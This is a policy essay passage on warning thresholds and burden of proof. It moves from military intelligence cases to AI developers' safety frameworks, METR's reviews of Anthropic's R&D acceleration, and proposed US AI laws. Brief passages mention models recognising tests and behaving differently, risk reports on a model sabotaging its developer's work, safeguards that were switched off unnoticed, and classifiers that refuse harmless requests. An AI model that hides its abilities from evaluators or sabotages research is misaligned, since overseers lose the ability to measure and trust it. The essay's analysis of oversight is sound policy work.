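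But planners usually hedge against the attack they expect. O'Rourke complained that Betts's *Surprise Attack* overlooked a Soviet attack through neutral Austria, which would have given NATO another 200 miles of front to defend. Firing positions in northern Germany would have been little help there. Israel's fortifications along the Suez Canal, built before 1973 behind a high wall of sand, may have encouraged the belief that the regular army could hold the line without reserves. Egyptian engineers cut through the sand in a few hours with high-pressure hoses.

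Jack Davis, a CIA veteran, proposed changing who is responsible for warning. He thinks warning should aim to limit damage, not to predict accurately (Davis 2003). He compares the government to a homeowner, who can't know when a burglar will come but can install lights, locks and an alarm. The homeowner still has to decide how much to spend on protection from a burglary that may never happen. In government, the equivalent decision belongs to policymakers.

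Davis therefore wants policymakers to take part in every stage of warning, including choosing which threats to study and which indicators to watch. He describes the period before 11 September 2001 as a case of "inconvenient warning", in which officials received and believed the warning but did not pay for adequate protection. He thinks they might have acted if they had helped reach the judgment. Such cooperation could also make warnings more useful. One senior policymaker had complained to Davis's colleagues about warnings that seemed to be issued only to meet weekly deadlines and quotas, and others said analysts didn't appreciate how many resources a government would have to shift to take each warning seriously.

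Policymakers and analysts can build a practical response ladder by agreeing before a crisis that a particular indication will trigger a particular step. Policymakers know the drawbacks of each step, and analysts know what evidence they are likely to get and how soon. With an agreement in place, they have less to argue about when the indication appears.

Davis admits that policymakers may dominate the process, as he thinks they did over Vietnam and Central America. His remedy is for leaders to show "zero tolerance" of abuses, but this is weak because some of those leaders may be applying the pressure themselves. At the meeting of 10 September 1962, for example, the reconnaissance experts told Rusk and Bundy that the new flight paths would leave the interior of Cuba uncovered, but they gave way when the officials began drawing the routes themselves. The head of the experts' committee later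 said that "good intelligence officers just listen". Davis modelled his proposal on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy officials and intelligence officers write assessments together. When he published it in January 2003, that committee had recently overestimated Iraq's weapons, much as the Americans had.

Davis is probably right that, at least in ordinary times, analysts whom officials ignore are a bigger problem than analysts who are too close to officials. In a crisis, policymakers should help decide how they would respond to each probability, but they shouldn't help estimate the probability itself.

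### When small steps provoke or become routine

The ladder depends on small steps doing little harm, which isn't always true. In the invented example, extra reconnaissance wastes only 1 if no attack is coming. If each round of flights also had a one-in-100 chance of starting a war with a loss of 1,000, the expected waste would be 11 and the threshold would rise from 1% to 10%. In 1941 Stalin feared provoking Germany in this way, though he seems to have misjudged the probability of attack.

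Partial mobilisation helped to start a war in 1914. Russia ordered it against Austria-Hungary on 29 July, hoping not to alarm Germany. But its generals had not prepared a workable plan for mobilising only part of the army, and they warned that trying would disrupt a full mobilisation later. The Tsar ordered full mobilisation the next day. Germany, whose war plan depended on moving faster than Russia, declared war on Russia on 1 August. Leaders can't count on a middle step in a crisis unless their armed forces have planned for it and the leaders know how the other side is likely to react.

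Even defensive measures can alarm an adversary who sees them. After the false alarm of November 1979, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger of the mistake. Dispersing ships or strengthening shelters is usually safer than moving bombers, because an adversary has less reason to mistake it for preparation to attack. Measures the adversary doesn't notice are safer still, but they have no deterrent effect.

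Small steps can also lose their meaning through repetition. The US government published a five-colour scale of terrorist threat from 2002 to 2011, and the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. People who saw the same colour year after year could not tell from it whether to do anything on a given day. Officials found it easy to raise the level but had little reason to lower it, since they would be blamed if an attack followed.

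It would help if an alert expired after a set period, such as two weeks, unless officials justified renewing it. This would shift the burden of proof to those who wanted to keep the alert, and staff would be less likely to get used to it. An enemy who knew the expiry date could wait for it, so officials should keep the date secret and check the evidence again before letting the alert lapse.

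## Who must prove what under AI developers' safety rules

Several AI companies have published what they call safety frameworks, which list danger signs and the precautions each one should trigger. Governments rarely agree on such a list before a crisis. Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. Each company judges for itself whether its models show these danger signs.

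### From a test result to a safeguard

A framework begins with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's rules require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has one for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The developer tests each new model for this ability, for instance by comparing how well people plan an attack with and without the model's help. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, including better protection against theft of the model and classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones.

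Biology thresholds follow the old military precept that Grabo rejected, because they are based on what a model can do and not on whether anyone intends to use it for an attack. That is reasonable for a product with millions of users, whose intentions no developer can know. But it means the chance that a model has crossed a threshold is different from the chance of a catastrophe.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could give real help with a biological weapon. If it could, there is a 0.5% chance each year that somebody would use it for an attack that wouldn't otherwise happen. The overall chance of such an attack is then 0.1% a year. Suppose also that safeguards would cost $100 million a year (A) and prevent half (e) of a $1 trillion loss (L). The rule A/(eL) gives a response threshold of 0.02% a year, so the developer should add the safeguards. If the chance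 that the model had the ability were only 2%, the chance of an attack would be 0.01% a year, which is below the threshold, and the developer could leave them out. The figures are invented, but they show why it can make sense to add safeguards to a model that is probably harmless.

### Danger shown, not ruled out or expected

Tests are often inconclusive, so it matters a great deal what the rules require when nobody is sure.

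| Trigger | What sets off the safeguards | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Danger shown | Tests establish that the model has the ability | The developer may release the model without them |
| Danger not ruled out | The developer can't make a convincing case that the model lacks the ability | The developer must add them |
| Danger expected | A forecast that the ability is coming, even if no present model has it | It depends how confident the forecast has to be |

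The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relied on tests specified in advance, with a safety margin. In October 2024 Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. Under a later version, the company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and otherwise had to use stronger ones. The burden of proof was therefore on whoever wanted to release a model with only the ordinary safeguards.

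A February 2026 rewrite of the policy moved part of that burden back. Anthropic now recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't cause a catastrophe, but says it can't commit to meeting that standard alone. It must still publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. But if the explanation fails to convince outsiders, the policy doesn't generally require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic promises to delay development until it has a strong argument only in limited circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors.

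The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that this broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause while others don't, the least careful ones set the pace. In the rule for alerts, this argument concerns e, the share of the loss that a response prevents. If a pause by every leading developer would prevent 60% of the expected loss and a pause by one would prevent 6%, the probability of danger must be ten times as high to justify a lone pause.

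That reasoning is sound if the other developers would carry on, but each developer can assume this about the rest. It also applies much more to pauses than to ordinary safeguards, since classifiers on a company's own model do some good whatever its rivals do. Anthropic seems to accept this distinction, because it still promises to maintain its biological safeguards regardless of what competitors do.

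### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had never used before. The company's system card, which reports the model's test results, describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. The ratio was 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, which Anthropic kept under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards.

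The groups were small, and a good plan falls far short of a working weapon. Anthropic announced that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4, although it had been possible for every earlier model. It didn't claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it said that it might relax the safeguards if further study showed they were unnecessary. If the rule had required proof of danger, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with the ASL-2 safeguards.

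The classifiers were the main ongoing burden of the alert. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points. A version published in January 2026 added only about 1% to computing, so the alert required much less extra computing after Anthropic had committed to it. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, which slowed some of its staff's work.

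But eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor and argued that the biological danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and much less from the few employees able to steal a model. That is plausible, but because Anthropic eased the requirement days before it had to meet it, outsiders can't be sure that this was the reason.

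### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI's framework rates a model's biology capability as "High" if the model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of this, and in June it said it expected upcoming models to reach that level. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm and called the decision precautionary.

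OpenAI seems to have made the decision both because it hadn't ruled the danger out and because it had forecast a month earlier that the danger was coming. The safeguards included training the model to refuse, monitors that checked conversations about biology, and bans for people who misused it. OpenAI also offered $25,000 to the first person who found one method that got past the biological safeguards on every test question. Some of the burden fell on biologists with legitimate questions, whom the monitors could also block, and OpenAI planned separate access for vetted institutions. It doesn't seem to have published an estimate of the total burden.

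### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind built the third trigger into its tests. Its framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm, and sets a lower "alert threshold" for each. A model that passes the alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind concluded that the model hadn't reached the critical level but that a version released within months might, so it sped up work on safeguards.

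This response put little burden on the company because it didn't have to hold the model back. In August 2025 another model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind added safeguards as a precaution. Google reported that Deep Think refused more harmless requests than 2.5 Pro did. The added safeguards may be part of the reason.

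Like strategic warning, an alert threshold gives a developer time to prepare, but how much time depends on how fast models improve. If the gap between the alert and the critical level is six months of progress at the current rate, and progress then doubles in speed, the warning comes only three months ahead. A developer that needs four months to build the safeguards would finish too late, even though every test had worked as intended.

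### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

AI systems that do much of the research on their successors could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this speed-up, met either by models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or by a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

The second case has three parts, each with its own standard of proof. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress. It must be plausible that AI's contribution to research accounts for much of the doubling. It must also seem likely that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues. Doubling means as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the old pace. If models normally improve ninefold a year on some measure, a doubled pace would improve them 81-fold in a year.

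In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, which concerned the automation of AI research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage Anthropic's own work, similar to the report its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

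Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests. Anthropic was therefore probably right, but it hadn't met the burden of proof when it released the model.

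Anthropic's next risk report, in August, put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR used figures in the unpublished version to calculate a factor of 1.97. The public wording was true, but readers could not tell from it that the company was 1.5% below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it hadn't.

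If Anthropic had still needed to show that it was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, a factor of 1.97 would clearly not have been enough. Under the 2026 policy, the threshold counts as met only "if we determine" that it is, so it counted as unmet while Anthropic was uncertain.

### The statement of 10 November 2026

Anthropic disclosed its view of the threshold in documents it filed for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner traces how one paragraph in those documents changed. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build rather than on what its current models had shown. A day earlier it had judged that its newest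 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is heading. Acting on an expectation also makes sense for this danger, because much of the evidence consists of what Anthropic calls "lagging indicators". By the time a new model's scores show a faster pace, the research behind it is already finished. The order-of-battle analysts of 1950 had a similar problem when they waited to identify Chinese units before recording that any had moved.

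Outsiders can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. Five days earlier, though, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

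Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. That chance would easily have triggered a rule that required Anthropic to rule out a doubling, but not one that required proof of it. Whether the figure could be expected to pass 2 depended on the trend. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. With the figure already near 1.9, Anthropic needed to forecast only a small increase to conclude that it would pass 2.

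The 40% is less certain than it looks, because METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. The comparison period may also differ from the baseline in Anthropic's policy. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Those forecasts were too low, which is a reason to act before a forecast is certain.

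Reaching the threshold required Anthropic to do little that was new. Its plans for that point include ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. It had launched the security projects by April. It had also promised to develop an in-house method of finding ways past its safeguards that would outperform the outsiders it pays to look for them, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it achieved this on 6 October. A response that adds so little work doesn't need strong evidence, so Anthropic was right not to wait for proof.

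The policy does not require a pause at this threshold unless one of its conditions about competitors applies. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks and says that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. Amodei said the purpose was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The pause shows that a developer will sometimes sacrifice much more than its rules require, but the company's leaders were free to decide otherwise.

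### The developer as judge

A government pays for a needless alert, and its own citizens suffer if it misses an attack. An AI developer pays for its safeguards and loses sales when it delays a model, but most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people. If a developer would bear only 1% of the loss and considered only its own interests, its response threshold would be 100 times as high as the one best for everyone. Reputation, lawsuits and the moral beliefs of its staff narrow that gap. Companies do sometimes pay for precautions without proof of danger, as they did in 2025, although those precautions were much cheaper than abandoning a model would have been.

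The developer also writes the threshold and can change it. Anthropic revised its definition of AI-accelerated progress in April 2026 and again in July, a week before the date that METR examined. In July it clarified that the threshold isn't met if the overall pace of progress is steady, even if AI is making research much faster than it would otherwise be. If AI doubled the pace while other causes halved it, the threshold wouldn't be met. Anthropic explains that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace wouldn't show, and admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

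The explanation is reasonable, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He wants companies to honour their thresholds even then. Following a badly written rule would sometimes waste money, but outsiders have little reason to trust a rule that a developer can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient. A developer could address both concerns by applying each change only to models it hasn't begun to test.

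The developer also holds the evidence. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological-weapons classifiers had been switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company then downgraded its February verdict. It deserves credit for the disclosure, but its own staff had missed the gap for most of a year, and outsiders who read the February report had no way to find it.

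### When tests miss an ability

Even an honest developer can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability. If ten people try to complete a dangerous task with a model's help and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a success rate of 1% or more, about 300 people would have to try and all fail. No developer could run trials that large for every new model.

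Testers may also fail to bring out a model's full capabilities. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. A model that succeeds in 5% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time, so the omission can make a capable model look weak. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations.

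Some tests have become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had "saturated", meaning that models score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". A saturated test can't show that a model is safe or how dangerous it is. It will therefore trigger a rule that applies unless danger is ruled out, but not a rule that applies only once danger is shown.

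This is why critics worry, with some reason, that every new model will trigger a "cannot rule out" rule. Three weeks after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI treated its next main model, GPT-5, as High in biology too, again without definitive evidence. But not every new model triggers such a rule. In October 2025 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with the weaker ASL-2 safeguards because the company could still rule out the danger.

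Safeguards that impose little burden can be triggered every time with little harm. They become a permanent precaution, like the firing positions that Betts wanted NATO to prepare in peacetime. Anthropic, for example, now promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections without deciding afresh for each model. Triggering a pause every time would be disastrous, because no developer could ever release a stronger model. The three triggers therefore suit different steps of a response ladder. A developer can prepare safeguards when it expects a danger and apply them when it can't rule the danger out, but it needs considerably stronger evidence to stop work. How much stronger depends on how much harm a wrong release could do, so the evidence required may still be far short of proof.

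### What outside evaluators can correct

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on unreleased models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether its own conclusions depended on the missing material.

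This access mattered because only someone who had seen the private August report could calculate the figure of 1.97, and only someone with data on unreleased models could show how much faster progress had become. Outsiders can also catch poor reasoning, as METR did with the staff survey in February. METR had more freedom than under earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review published on 20 October, explains that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but neither did so nor removed anything.

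Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about acceleration, saying that the information could speed up other developers. That concern is serious, because publishing the methods behind faster progress could spread the danger that METR was measuring. But a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could give the same reason, and readers can't tell how much each motive explains a particular deletion. METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, so it relied partly on records and answers that Anthropic chose to supply.

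Evaluators have no power over the decision either. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The outside reviewer then has 30 days to comment, and the company may act before the comments arrive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review and must approve the reviewer, but the company doesn't have to change anything if the review is critical. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually judge developers' arguments for safety, possibly under national laws.

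It is also unclear whether the November determination made an outside review mandatory. The policy requires one when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic says it has met the threshold because of models it expects to build, but it doesn't consider its newest released model to have crossed it.

Evaluators could help more, without revealing any secrets, by publishing a probability. METR called it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, which could mean 20% to one reader and 60% to another. If people who had seen the private evidence gave a figure, regulators, investors and rival developers could compare it with their own thresholds for action.

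## Setting warning thresholds for AI in public policy

Even if evaluators published such a probability, no government has said how high it would have to be to stop a model's release. Officials have mostly argued about how much evidence of danger they need before they regulate at all.

AI models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may commit itself to rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 by an international group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The first edition, published in January 2025, mentioned two ways of easing it. A government can agree in advance that certain evidence of danger will trigger certain measures, which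 puts the burden of proof on those who claim there is a danger. Or it can require developers to supply evidence of safety before release, which puts the burden on the developers.

### Evidence that nobody is looking for

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof for regulation can cause governments to neglect some risks altogether. Evidence of a risk may be missing because companies choose what to disclose about their models, because researchers can count rude answers far more easily than they can measure a slow change in how people vote or work, or because the harm has never happened before. The paper also notes that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence partly to delay regulation.

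They want governments to start with rules that produce evidence. Their 15 goals include registering powerful models, reporting incidents, paying for independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. All seven jurisdictions they examined, including the United States, China and the European Union, could do more of this.

Tobacco and fossil fuels are convenient examples because both turned out to be harmful. A fair history of calls for more evidence would also include cases like saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. The United States required a warning label on products containing saccharin from 1977 until 2000, when Congress dropped the requirement after researchers had found that the mechanism in rats didn't apply to people. But the label was an inexpensive response to weak evidence, so the case also supports starting with modest rules.

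Paying for more evidence can be worthwhile even when the known risk doesn't yet justify drastic action. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and delaying its release would cost $2 billion and avert a tenth of the loss. Delay is then justified only if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%, so the government should allow the release. Now suppose an outside test costs $20 million, flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the test flags the model, the estimated chance of catastrophe rises to about 7.5%, which justifies delay. Testing first and delaying only after a flag has an expected gain of about $566 million over releasing the model untested. That gain would be much smaller if the model could detect the test and behaved well only then.

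American states have mostly passed modest AI laws. Those in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest ones failed, while those close to what companies already did became law. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them.

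### The case against drastic precaution

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agree that better evidence is needed but oppose drastic measures without it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, banks and factories adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This slow pace would give people time to notice problems and keep control.

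Narayanan and Kapoor particularly distrust policies that restrict who may build powerful models. They argue that such policies are hard to enforce and concentrate the technology in a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the places where harm would occur. A government worried about AI-assisted hacking would repair vulnerable software, and would benefit from that even if human hackers turned out to be the main threat.

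Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of calculation used to set a threshold. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an engineer can calculate the chance that a bridge will fail from tested theory. Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe have neither basis, so they think multiplying them by an enormous loss produces a number with no authority.

There is good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 3% and not 1%, but a government's decisions still imply a threshold. A government that refuses a delay costing $2 billion, when the delay would prevent $500 billion of a $1 trillion loss, is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 0.4%. It may have good reasons to think the chance is that low, but it is still making a judgment about probability.

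The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people often adopt AI quickly even for serious work, whatever their employers' rules. In November 2025, some of its members published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor. They still disagreed about how fast AI would advance, but they agreed that transparency and auditing are useful, that governments should be able to track what the industry is doing, and that a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research would be bad.

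METR later found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, which counts against the expectation of gradual change, at least inside the laboratory. It doesn't show that hospitals will adopt the results any faster. But a catastrophe that starts inside an AI company wouldn't depend on that adoption, and resilience would help less against it than against hackers or fraudsters.

### What a delay has to achieve

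Much of this dispute concerns whether the proposed response would work. If the same delay costs $2 billion (A) and the possible loss is again $1 trillion (L), the response threshold, A/(eL), depends on e, the share of the loss that the delay averts.

| Share of the loss averted | Threshold if the delay costs $2 billion | Threshold if it costs $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 10% | 2% | 20% |
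| 1% | 20% | Never worthwhile |

Two officials who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% will disagree about the $2 billion delay if one thinks it would avert half the loss and the other thinks it would avert 1%. But two officials who put the chance at 1% and 15% will both support the delay if they agree it would avert half the loss, and both oppose it if they agree it would avert 1%. More research on how dangerous the model is would do little to resolve the first pair's disagreement, and the second pair can reach a decision without it.

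The share of the loss that a delay averts depends on questions that people can investigate. A delay helps only if the developer finds the problem in that time, can fix it, and doesn't lose ground to a rival who releases something equally dangerous. A six-week delay without testing therefore averts almost none of the loss. If testing has an 80% chance of finding the problem, the developer has a 50% chance of fixing it, and rivals would undo half the benefit, the delay averts 20% of the loss and the threshold is 1%.

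A delay can also do harm. Suppose it adds half a percentage point to the chance that a less careful developer causes the same catastrophe. By the formula for provocative alerts, the $2 billion delay is then justified only at a probability above 1.4% if it averts half the original loss, and above 70% if it averts 1%. Critics of a pause by one company or country usually make some version of this argument, which is much stronger than the claim that nobody has proved the danger.

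### Thresholds stated as risks

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that developers and regulators should state how much risk is too much. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold covers how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For example, it might say that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack of a certain size by more than a stated amount. Other industries already use such thresholds, including aviation, where manufacturers have to show that a catastrophic system failure is extremely improbable, usually taken to mean a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour.

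Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were better founded than capability thresholds but much harder to apply, because nobody could yet estimate the risks reliably. They therefore recommended using a risk threshold to set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the capability thresholds. For example, a regulator might tolerate an added 0.01% chance a year of a biological attack, while experts estimate that a model able to help novices would add 0.1%. The capability threshold would then be the point at which a model can give novices that help, and a developer whose model crosses it would need safeguards that stop nine in ten such attacks. They also argued that regulators have the best claim to set the tolerable level of risk, because the public bears most of the harm.

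In practice, developers have adopted capability thresholds but have mostly not published the risk levels behind them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a month before the paper appeared, 16 companies promised to say at what point severe risks would be intolerable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to define risk tiers in advance, based mainly on what models can do.

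The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, comes closer to a true risk threshold, though it gives no figure. It would count protection against catastrophe as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

That test has a flaw that also affects responses to military warnings. It compares releasing the model with never releasing it, when the realistic alternative is to release it later or with better safeguards. A model with $20 billion in benefits and a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe passes, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. It passes even if the developer has refused a $1 billion safeguard that would have halved the risk, saving an expected $5 billion. A better rule would also compare each further precaution's benefit with its cost.

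### How a law places the burden

The burden of proof in a safety law can depend on what happens if a deadline passes. Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application, repeatedly found it incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company could not sell a new drug until the agency approved it, even if the review was still unfinished at the deadline.

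With asbestos, the regulator had the burden of proof. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products and issued it in 1989. Hardly anyone doubted by 1991 that asbestos caused cancer, but a court overturned most of the ban that year, partly because the agency hadn't shown that less burdensome rules would be inadequate.

Like the 1938 drug law, AI proposals can let a product go ahead because the regulator missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to evaluate a model before release but wouldn't let it block the release. The developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by the deadline, so a shortage of testers would have the same effect as a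 good result.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who has to act when the evidence is unclear.

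| Proposal | Who tests the model | If the evidence is inconclusive | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | The model stays unreleased, because it needs approval | Announced on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | The developer can release it unless the government steps in | Revised bill; the July version is in committee |
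| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | It depends on how the government writes its safety standards | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act, announced by Schiff (Targeted News Service), puts the burden of proof on the developer most clearly. According to Hashim and colleagues, its licensing system would in effect write the Trump administration's existing approach into law. But requiring a licence doesn't settle how strong the developer's proof must be. An agency that approves any model with a plausible safety argument may let through more danger than an agency that can only block models, if the second agency blocks them readily.

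The FRONTIER Act leaves more to developers. The July text requires a developer to publish a safety framework and state its risk thresholds, but lets the developer choose them. The largest developers also need an assessment by a licensed outside organisation. This assessor can lose its licence if a model it verified proves inadequately protected, unless it reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Needless objections are not among the listed grounds for revocation. Assessors therefore have a reason to be strict, although strict ones may lose customers if developers choose their own assessors.

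The July text also allows the regulator to raise the amount of computing that brings a model under the law, but not to lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the regulator couldn't extend the law to them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, even when only the developer was using it. The July bill would also have stopped states from passing certain new AI laws. The revised bill drops this provision and sets no binding federal safety standards.

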